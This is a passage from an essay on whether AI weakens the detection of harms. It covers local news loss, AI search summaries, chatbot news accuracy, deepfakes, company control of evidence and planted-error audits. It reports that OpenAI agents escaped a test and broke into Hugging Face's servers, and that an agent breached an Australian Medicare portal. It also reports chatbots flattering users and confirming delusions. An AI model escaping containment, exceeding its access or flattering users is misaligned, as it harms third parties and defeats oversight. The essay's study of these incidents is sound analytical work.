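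That argument fails if prosecutors began searching harder at the same time. Matherly and Greenwood interviewed federal prosecutors, who said it would be almost impossible to respond to a newspaper's closure by devoting more resources to corruption. Drug charges did not change, which suggests prosecutors had not become more aggressive in general. Brazilian data gave a similar result, though with more statistical uncertainty.

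The timing fits less well. In a small sample of cases, the crimes began an average of about nine years before the charge. Charges were already about 9 per cent higher in the second year after a closure, so many of those crimes had probably begun while the paper was still publishing. The effect grew to about 20 per cent by the ninth year, and that later growth is easier to explain by officials becoming bolder.

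Newspapers may also prevent corruption more by deterring it than by detecting it. Matherly and Greenwood point out that law enforcement uncovers most corruption through its own investigations, and that newspapers usually publicise it afterwards. Officials may overestimate what reporters would find, and so take more risks once the paper has closed. The study found no strong evidence for this or any other mechanism. But if the deterrence explanation is right, the closures only partly support the first premise of the argument about AI, because prosecutors were still catching people.

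Li, Matherly and Greenwood found in *Opioid Overdose and The Fourth Estate* that drug overdose deaths per person also rose after major newspapers closed. Death registers record these deaths without relying on prosecutors or reporters. However, the same economic decline could contribute to both closures and overdoses.

Online media did not make up for the loss in any of the three main studies. Gao and colleagues found about the same effect in states with high and low internet use, and Matherly and Greenwood found no significant benefit from non-profit newsrooms or local news websites. These findings give little reason to hope that AI will fill the gap by making news cheaper to distribute, since the scarce part was gathering it.

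### AI summaries and news traffic

AI did not cause the closures in the studies of borrowing and corruption, whose data end in 2015 and 2018. Newspapers had already been losing classified advertising to websites and readers to national competitors for years. Google introduced AI Overviews, the summaries above many of its search results, only in 2024. The question is how much AI adds to this decline.

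Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

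These figures cannot show how many clicks the summaries prevented, as *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) acknowledges in reporting the same results. Google showed summaries for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word, but only 8 per cent of one- or two-word searches. Someone who asks when a war ended may need no further reading, but someone who types the name of a newspaper probably wants to visit its website.

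A randomised experiment avoids this problem. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes one by Agarwal and Sen, which followed 1,000 users for two weeks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a field experiment in which the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent and users were no more satisfied with their searches. The gap in Pew's data was 47 per cent, so the summaries may explain most of that gap.

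News sites have lost visitors since then. Google search traffic to sites measured by the analytics company Chartbeat fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*, Nic Newman's annual report for the Reuters Institute at Oxford. Publishers surveyed for the report expected to lose more than 40 per cent of their search traffic over three years, but they have a stake in the argument. Changes in Google's rankings or in readers' habits could account for some of the fall so far.

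The effect on revenue is harder to establish and probably varies widely. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70 per cent of its advertising revenue. A newspaper funded by subscriptions would suffer less at first, but it also finds new subscribers through search. If a site gets 30 per cent of its visits from search and search traffic falls by a third, it loses 10 per cent of its visits. A newsroom that has already been shrinking for twenty years could lose its last council reporter as a result. No study has yet shown that losses from AI summaries lead to less reporting and more misconduct.

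### How accurately AI reports the news

Readers who don't click through to the original article depend on the AI's version of the story. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a project of the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was seriously wrong or missing in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

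An answer could be correct and still count towards the 45 per cent if it credited the wrong broadcaster, so the figure does not mean that nearly half the answers were false. The judges also worked for organisations that compete with AI for an audience. An earlier BBC test had produced worse results, so the assistants were already improving.

Chatbots did better in a newer test. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in February 2026, each based on a BBC story published that day. The best four got more than 90 per cent right. When the researchers later removed the answer options, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 per cent across the six. The BBC is unusually easy for search software to find, so the chatbots might do worse on a small town's newspaper.

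The chatbots' accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 per cent when a question contained a subtle false premise, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64 per cent of the time. A resident who half-remembers a rumour about the mayor is likely to ask this sort of question. The chatbots were also less accurate in Hindi, at 79 per cent compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other services. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

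More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' errors came from failing to find the right source. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. That helps readers only if somebody has written the article. In 2005 even a perfect chatbot could not have told the people of Bell what Rizzo earned if no reporter or official had published it. In *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, Wihbey (2024) raises a related worry that systems trained on past data will neglect knowledge that people have not yet made public.

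An audit of 1,500 American newspapers, cited by Suzgun and colleagues, found that about 9 per cent of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated. AI use was most common at small local outlets, and papers rarely disclosed it. A machine-written weather report may free a reporter to attend a council meeting. But if a local paper publishes an AI's mistake and a chatbot then cites the paper, the mistake will seem to the reader to have two sources when it has only one.

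### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Even when a reporter obtains evidence of wrongdoing, the accused can try to discredit it by falsely calling it fake. The benefit a liar gains this way is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested this tactic in *The Liar's Dividend* with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician falsely dismiss the story as misinformation.

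Politicians who falsely called a written report fake won more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, among both supporters and opponents. The lie largely failed against video, and it did not reduce people's general trust in the media. However, the experiments predate the most convincing video generators, and people who have since seen many realistic fakes may be easier to persuade that a real video is fake.

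Recordings can settle disputes about what someone said. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini argues that the possibility of being recorded also keeps people honest when no recording exists. A councillor describing a private meeting has to consider that somebody may have recorded it. If she could dismiss any recording as a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI, she would have less reason to tell the truth. Testimony would then become less reliable, even about events that nobody filmed or faked.

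Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks such fears are exaggerated. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), he points out that people have faked photographs since the early days of photography, and this has not destroyed trust in photography. He argues that recordings are trustworthy only because of social norms about how to make and share them, and that those norms can survive a new method of forgery. He also objects that proposed remedies focus too much on technology.

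The video experiments fit Rini's account of how much weight recordings carry, but they do not show that recordings are about to lose that weight. Habgood-Coote's reply is persuasive where a reputable organisation can say who filmed something and what happened to the file. It is weaker in a town like Bell. If a resident posts a genuine video of a bribe and no newsroom can check it, the official's denial may be the only other information people have.

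### AI fakes in elections

Elections are the best-known test of whether AI fakes mislead the public. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and concluded that AI had little effect on the elections of 2024, contrary to many predictions. They argue that votes are hard to change by any method because voters pay limited attention to political messages, and that misleading material was plentiful before AI added to it.

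At least one national party organisation used a deepfake in campaigning for the 2026 American midterm elections. In October 2025 the committee that works to elect Republican senators released a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying "every day gets better for us" during a government shutdown. Schumer had said those words to a news outlet, but the footage was fake. A small label disclosed the use of AI. Only some states require campaigns to label such material, so voters elsewhere may get no warning.

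The video shows that a party was willing to use the technology, but not that it changed any votes. Simon and Altay's broader point that voters are hard to persuade could still hold, although evidence from 2024 cannot show how voters respond to more convincing fakes. Chatbots that openly tried to persuade people did shift opinions in experiments, but they had whole conversations to do it, unlike a short advertisement.

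### An investigation that used AI

AI can also help reporters with the slow work of going through documents. In 2016 *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* investigated doctors who had sexually abused patients. State medical boards had disciplined many of them, but the records were scattered across the country and often described the abuse in vague language. The reporters wrote software to collect more than 100,000 disciplinary documents, then used machine learning to score each one by how likely it was to involve sexual misconduct. They read the likely cases themselves and found that boards had disciplined about 2,400 doctors for sexual misconduct involving patients, and that half of those doctors still had a licence to practise.

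No single board's files would have revealed the national pattern, and a few reporters could hardly have read every document. People checked the cases the software selected, which kept its false alarms out of print. Cases it wrongly scored as unlikely would have been harder to notice. A newsroom using this method can estimate how many it has missed by also reading a random sample of the low-scoring documents.

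## Evidence that companies and governments control

The Atlanta reporters could find a national pattern because they obtained the medical boards' files. Nobody outside an AI company can obtain its users' conversations, which are the most direct record of what people ask AI and how they respond to its answers. The companies also keep most of their internal test results private, including those for unreleased models.

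### What outsiders can work out

Anyone can send messages to a released model and study its replies, as Cheng and colleagues did when they measured flattery. But outsiders can't use this method to measure how often real users send such messages. Suppose a model endorses a delusion in 10 per cent of the conversations where a user expresses one, and the service handles 100 million conversations a day. The model would endorse 10,000 delusions a day if users express them in one conversation in 1,000, but 100 a day if they do so in one in 100,000. An outside experiment would find the same 10 per cent rate in both cases.

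Researchers can ask volunteers for their chat histories, but volunteers may not be typical users, and they will probably hold back the conversations that embarrass them most. A company can study every conversation it stores. It can also give randomly chosen users a different version of its model, which creates a comparison group that outsiders lack. However, chat logs seldom show what users did after the conversation, and privacy is a good reason not to publish them.

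### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one of the largest studies of such logs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

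A severe risk of distorted beliefs, such as the AI confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. In the risky conversations, the AI seldom invented falsehoods and more often agreed too readily with what the user already believed. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

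The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Other users had sent messages drafted by the AI and regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found no cases of distorted moral judgment, but their method could detect one only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. The count therefore mostly omits people who never realise they have been misled.

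Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to the average one. This supports the earlier laboratory finding that people rate flattering answers highly, although the data cover only users who chose to leave a rating. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on short-term approval may be a mistake, but they also say that people may simply like to defer. Among rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe risk seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have begun leaving ratings.

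The grading is hard to assess. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would pass it on every conversation that people hadn't called severe. The grader was also a Claude model judging other Claude models, so it may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic published the grader's instructions, which outsiders could use on donated conversations, but outsiders can't check the rates for Claude's users as a whole.

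In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates would mean about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change such low rates considerably. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, the false positives alone would outnumber the users estimated to show signs of psychosis or mania.

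OpenAI counted users per week and Anthropic counted conversations, so their figures can't be compared. OpenAI's figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress, because people who are already unwell may turn to it for help.

Robert Kehoe had similar control over the evidence on lead and used it to defend leaded petrol. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have published findings against their own interest, but they still chose which questions to study and which results to release. If a company has published nothing about an effect, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, never looked, or withheld the result.

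### METR's access to Anthropic

Companies can also let an outside evaluator see their internal evidence. The most detailed recent example concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research rather than how it affects users, but a study of either would face the same problems of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

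In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could help its competitors build AI faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

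METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more harmful, because another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same material.

Even so, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version was less certain, putting the central estimate just below 2 and adding that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

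On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of the British House of Commons, then asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026) and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but does not prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence. This is a fair point, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

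Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that this is enough, arguing that auditing assumes agreed standards and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict is therefore a matter of judgment, and researchers can't develop better standards if they never see the evidence behind it.

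These arrangements are also largely voluntary. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). On 3 December the British government told Parliament that its AI Security Institute still has a strong relationship with Anthropic and continues to test the most capable models before release (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). Both statements can be true, since the government did not claim that the institute tests every model.

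### Insiders and late disclosure

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out, as Kris Hansen did at 3M. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, but the two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

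Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

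Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. The effect on other staff may matter more for detecting harms. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the three researchers as worrying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and work as they did before. If so, employees could report fewer problems even if there were more of them. An independent body could test this by surveying staff anonymously and comparing the concerns they describe with those they have formally raised.

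Governments also depend on companies to report incidents promptly. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Evidence such as server logs may disappear before a government learns of a breach and can investigate it.

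In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter sent on 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Britain's minister for AI which reporting requirements covered incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

### A legal right to platform data

The European Union has gone further for social media and search engines. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request private data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study risks to society, such as effects on elections or mental health. A national regulator decides whether to approve each request. A company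 that objects that the data would expose trade secrets must propose another way to provide what the researchers need, whereas Anthropic's reply to Byrne offered no alternative.

The procedure for private data began only in October 2025. Early enforcement concerned a separate part of the article, which covers data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. That same month, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such data too difficult for researchers to obtain. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

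The law was written for platforms and search engines, so it is less clear whether it covers conversations with chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, and the Commission began considering whether to designate it. Designating the search feature might still not cover many of the personal conversations that Sharma and colleagues found most risky.

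### Whether politics and money are to blame

Redactions, dismissals and late disclosures are human decisions. None of them required AI to impair anyone's judgment, and 3M kept its findings about PFOS secret without AI. This supports the rival explanation that detection is failing for political and commercial reasons and that AI has little to do with it.

Doctorow (2026), in *The actual epistemic crisis*, calls AI's assault on reality an "opportunistic infection", one that takes hold when the immune system is already weak. Nobody can personally check food hygiene, building codes and the software in a car's brakes, so people rely on expert regulators. Doctorow thinks large corporations had captured many of those regulators long before AI arrived, and he cites tobacco and the opioid OxyContin. He also argues that scams work because they resemble how real institutions behave. People give personal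 details to a fake bank caller partly because real banks call and demand the same details, as his own had done that week.

Doctorow gives examples but does not measure how much of the damage each cause did. His metaphor implies that AI will do much less harm where institutions are sound. Regulatory capture can't explain why participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments trusted wrong answers about films. But a society with sound institutions might correct most such mistakes before they did any harm, so Doctorow could still be right about the overall harm.

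The timing of some losses clearly favours the rival explanation. *Who sifts?* (Buse and Hawkes, 2026) describes how the United States stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys in February 2025. For four decades these surveys had supplied figures on child deaths, nutrition and immunisation, and more than 90 countries relied on them. They cost about $47 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the US aid agency's budget. Surveys were under way or ready to start in 23 countries when the money stopped, and private donors have since paid for a smaller programme. The World Health Organization also planned to cut its director posts from 76 to about 34. AI caused neither the end of the surveys' funding nor the coming gap in ozone measurements.

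Buse and Hawkes point out that a language model will supply a figure for stunting (children being too short for their age) in any district, whether or not anyone has measured it. When a survey ended, an official would once have found a blank in the table. Now she can get a plausible number in seconds, so she may not realise that the measurements have stopped or press for them to resume. Buse and Hawkes give no evidence of how often this happens. Researchers could find out by asking officials for figures that don't exist and recording how many report a number anyway.

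Several comparisons would help separate the effects of AI from those of lost funding. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so it can't have started a decline that began earlier, as the decline of American newspapers did. If AI caused a later decline, detection should have worsened most in the fields and languages with the most AI-generated text, even where budgets stayed the same. If lost funding caused it, detection should recover when the money returns, even if the AI remains.

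Both causes may matter, and each may make the other's effect worse. Suppose researchers plant errors in the draft figures of several statistical offices. Offices with full budgets and little exposure to AI text miss 10 per cent of the errors. Budget cuts alone raise this to 20 per cent and AI text alone to 15, but offices with both miss 40 per cent. Restoring their budgets would then cut the share missed by 25 percentage points, and removing the AI text would cut it by 20. These add up to more than the 30-point increase, so asking what percentage of the damage was due to AI would make no sense.

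The commercial value of AI can also strengthen the political causes. In the same letter to the minister, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was to remain chair of a public research funding agency while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Anthropic redacted evidence because it could help competitors build AI faster, and that evidence becomes more valuable as AI speeds up research. If companies respond by redacting more, the acceleration will become harder to verify as it grows. So far the pressure has not all been toward secrecy, since Anthropic gave METR its closest access after the pace had increased.

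## Ways to keep measurement independent of AI

Full access to the companies' records would be of limited use if AI had also affected the people and instruments researchers rely on. Physicists faced a similar problem after 1945, when nuclear tests contaminated the steel around their radiation detectors.

### Old steel and old text

Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, so traces of radioactive fallout in the air ended up in new steel. Laboratories that measure very small amounts of radioactivity in people put the detector in a heavily shielded room to keep out other radiation, and radioactive walls would spoil the reading. Many US Department of Energy sites therefore built these rooms from steel made before the Second World War, according to *A Historically Significant Shield for In Vivo Measurements* (Lynch, 2007). One laboratory used steel from the scrapped battleship USS *Indiana*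 (Electronic Design, *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors*).

Fallout peaked in 1963 and has since dropped by more than 95 per cent, according to Science Focus' *Why WWII shipwrecks could soon help solve a cosmic mystery*, and new steel is now clean enough for most instruments. AI-generated text does not decay as fallout does.

Soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people began comparing earlier writing to this "low-background" steel. Researchers already use such writing as a baseline, for example to estimate how many biomedical papers were written with AI's help, much as Patterson used old samples as a baseline for lead. Storing text is cheap, but someone could alter or delete it, so several libraries should hold copies and compare them.

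Unlike a room built from old steel, which can help measure a person who walks in today, an archive of old text contains nothing about what people now write, know or believe. Wordfreq tracked word use in more than 40 languages. According to Language Hat's *Wordfreq Shuts Down*, which quotes a report by 404 Media, its creator ended the project because AI-generated spam had made the internet useless as a source. The old counts are still a good baseline, but they can't show how people's language has changed since.

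An archive can also lose access to new material. In August 2025 Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, relayed a report that Reddit would stop letting the Internet Archive save Reddit discussions and comments, leaving only the homepage.

Examiners could collect new observations by giving the same skill test each year to a random sample of people, on paper and under supervision so that nobody could consult AI. A fall in scores would be evidence that people had lost the skill, and steady scores would be evidence against it. Fernandes and colleagues had a simple version of such a baseline, because thousands of people had already answered the law school problems they used without AI.

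Leaked questions could hide a decline. If a tenth of the sample had seen them and scored 90 instead of 50, the average would rise by 4 points, enough to cancel a real fall of the same size. The examiners would have to keep the questions secret for years and watch for questions that people found harder only because the subject had become unfamiliar.

### Schools and workplaces that start later

A baseline can show that results have declined without showing why. If pupils did worse in 2027 than in 2019, AI might be responsible, but so might the school closures during the Covid pandemic. To separate the two effects, researchers need a comparison group that was not exposed to AI.

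An education authority could create a comparison group by introducing an AI tutor in stages. It might draw lots to decide which 30 of its 90 schools start this year, which 30 next year and which 30 the year after. Every pupil would take the same supervised test each summer. If scores fell by 6 points in the first 30 schools and by 2 points in those still waiting, the tutor would probably account for 4 points of the fall. Equal changes in both groups would be evidence that the tutor had not harmed the skills tested. The lottery matters because schools that choose to delay might differ in other ways, such as being poorer or having more cautious teachers.

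The main drawback is that pupils in the waiting schools miss any benefit. The comparison also ends once the last schools start using the tutor. Even before then, pupils in every group may use AI elsewhere, so the experiment would measure only what the tutor added.

Slow harms are especially hard to study this way. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* points out that a loss of skill may take years to appear, while AI changes so quickly that the results of a long study may no longer apply. For example, an authority that studied its AI tutor for five years would probably have replaced the tutor before the study ended.

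### A hospital with AI-free weeks

An employer can also ask everyone to work without AI from time to time. In a hypothetical hospital, 48 radiologists normally use AI to look for tumours on chest X-rays. Each week four of them work without it, in random order, so each doctor has one AI-free week in every twelve. The hospital mixes 25 old X-rays into each doctor's ordinary cases that week, all showing tumours that later tests confirmed, and records the share of these tumours the doctors miss. A colleague with AI checks the ordinary cases before patients receive their results.

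Over twelve weeks, the doctors examine 1,200 of the old X-rays. Suppose they miss 10 per cent of the tumours in the first cycle and 14 per cent a year later. Each doctor misses only one more tumour in 25 and may not notice, but a rise this large over 1,200 cases is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital compares the rise with results from a second hospital that runs the same test but has delayed adopting AI. If misses there rose from 10 to 11 per cent, perhaps because doctors had become busier, then AI probably accounts for 3 of the 4 percentage points at the first hospital. An equal rise at both hospitals would be evidence against a loss of skill from AI. The first hospital could also ask its doctors to estimate their own scores, to find out whether they had noticed any loss.

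Comparing weeks with AI to weeks without it could be misleading. Suppose doctors with AI miss 6 per cent throughout, while their miss rate without it rises from 10 to 14 per cent. The gap grows from 4 points to 8, which makes the AI appear more useful even though the only change is that the doctors have become worse without it.

Doctors who avoid their AI-free weeks would also distort the result, as METR's programmers did by holding back tasks. Suppose the 12 doctors who rely most on AI miss 23 per cent of tumours without it, and the other 36 miss 11 per cent, which gives the average of 14. If those 12 arrange to be on leave, the hospital will measure 11 per cent, the same as the second hospital, and wrongly conclude that AI has done no harm.

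Practice could bias the results in either direction. A doctor may do badly on the Monday of an AI-free week only because she is out of the habit of working without AI, so the hospital should check whether she has improved by Friday. But regular AI-free weeks also give her practice, which may preserve the skill they are meant to measure. A good result would then be weak evidence about hospitals whose doctors use AI all year.

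### Planted errors

A planted error is a fault that a tester slips into a paper, code or a case file to see whether the usual checks catch it. The tester knows where every planted fault is, so the share caught directly measures detection capacity. Nobody has to find the real harm first, or even agree that it exists. To track the share over time, the tester has to plant new faults of the same difficulty each year. The tester must also remove any missed faults before someone relies on the work.

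Medical journals were testing reviewers with planted errors before generative AI. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which more than 400 *BMJ* reviewers read each of three papers containing nine planted major errors, and found between 2.6 and 3 on average. *The Peer Review Process* recounts a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no reviewer found more than five of eight errors. A journal that found today that its reviewers miss two-thirds of planted errors would therefore have no grounds for blaming AI. If the share they caught fell from 30 to 15 per cent, on errors of equal difficulty, that would be much better evidence that detection had weakened, though the journal would still need a comparison group to show that AI was the cause. A steady or rising share would be evidence against the harm.

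The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can also be used to estimate the total number of real errors from the number they find. If reviewers find 60 real errors and catch 30 per cent of the planted ones, there were probably about 200 real errors. If they later find 50 but catch only 20 per cent of the planted ones, there were probably about 250. This calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

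That assumption is doubtful, as Litvak (2026) acknowledges in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. His first set of errors had been too easy to find for the test to be useful, so he made it harder, partly by deleting information. He also notes that publishing the test spoils it for future use. A journal would have to keep its planted errors secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether they were fair.

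A reviewer could catch every planted error by objecting to every sentence, so a good test also counts false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors of three levels of severity in 30 papers and gave twelve AI review systems both the altered papers and clean copies. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent on the clean copies. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers to measure what their AI checker missed. To measure false alarms, they checked by hand 316 possible mistakes that it had flagged in 60 published papers.

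Planted errors take up reviewers' time and can require other people's consent. For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers needed the original authors' permission to put ten errors in each of five medical papers to train junior doctors.

### The indicators of Kasneci and Kasneci

Kasneci and Kasneci propose planting faults in organisations' ordinary work with AI, rather than in separate experiments or training exercises, to find out whether people notice them, limit the damage and recover. One of their indicators is the share of planted errors that human reviewers detect. This would show whether a high approval rate reflects good outputs or poor review. For example, if reviewers approve 98 per cent of an AI system's outputs and catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the system is probably good, but if they catch only 5, the review is not an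 effective check.

Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest recording the average time to detection and recovery, the number of near misses that staff report, and the share of seriously wrong outputs corrected before anyone acts on them. The average time to detection can fall even when detection gets worse. Suppose that staff find six of ten faults after 5 days each and two more after 25 days, for an average of 10 days. If they find only six of ten the next year, again after 5 days each, the average falls to 5 days. When the faults are planted, the organisation at least knows how many remain undetected. Reported near misses are also hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more danger or more honest reporting.

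Kasneci and Kasneci say that these indicators will be more useful in some settings than in others. They also warn that closer monitoring can burden reviewers, intrude on privacy and make systems harder to use.

### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A second AI model is a useful check on the first only if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

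Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer to one question, and 36 of them did so on six more. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

Statisticians can express the effect of shared errors as the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, this effective number is

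n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would have been equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

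Better models still tend to make mistakes together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding five weaker models that anyone can download to a group of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority verdict was slightly more accurate than that of the six, but slightly less accurate than that of the best three.

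An organisation could try to choose checkers that are less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models by measuring how much space is saved when two models' texts are compressed together. The saving is larger when the texts share more patterns. On ten separate tests, the models that wrote least alike had about half as much correlated failure as those that wrote most alike. The method needs no answer key, but the relationship was modest once the researchers controlled for the models' ability and the meaning of their texts.

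Shared errors do less damage when any single checker can raise an alarm than when a majority has to agree. In Litvak's test, at least one system caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best single system caught 71. Combining the systems' alarms also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, for example, he had removed the researchers' statement that they had reported all their measures.

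### Surveys, physical samples and public money

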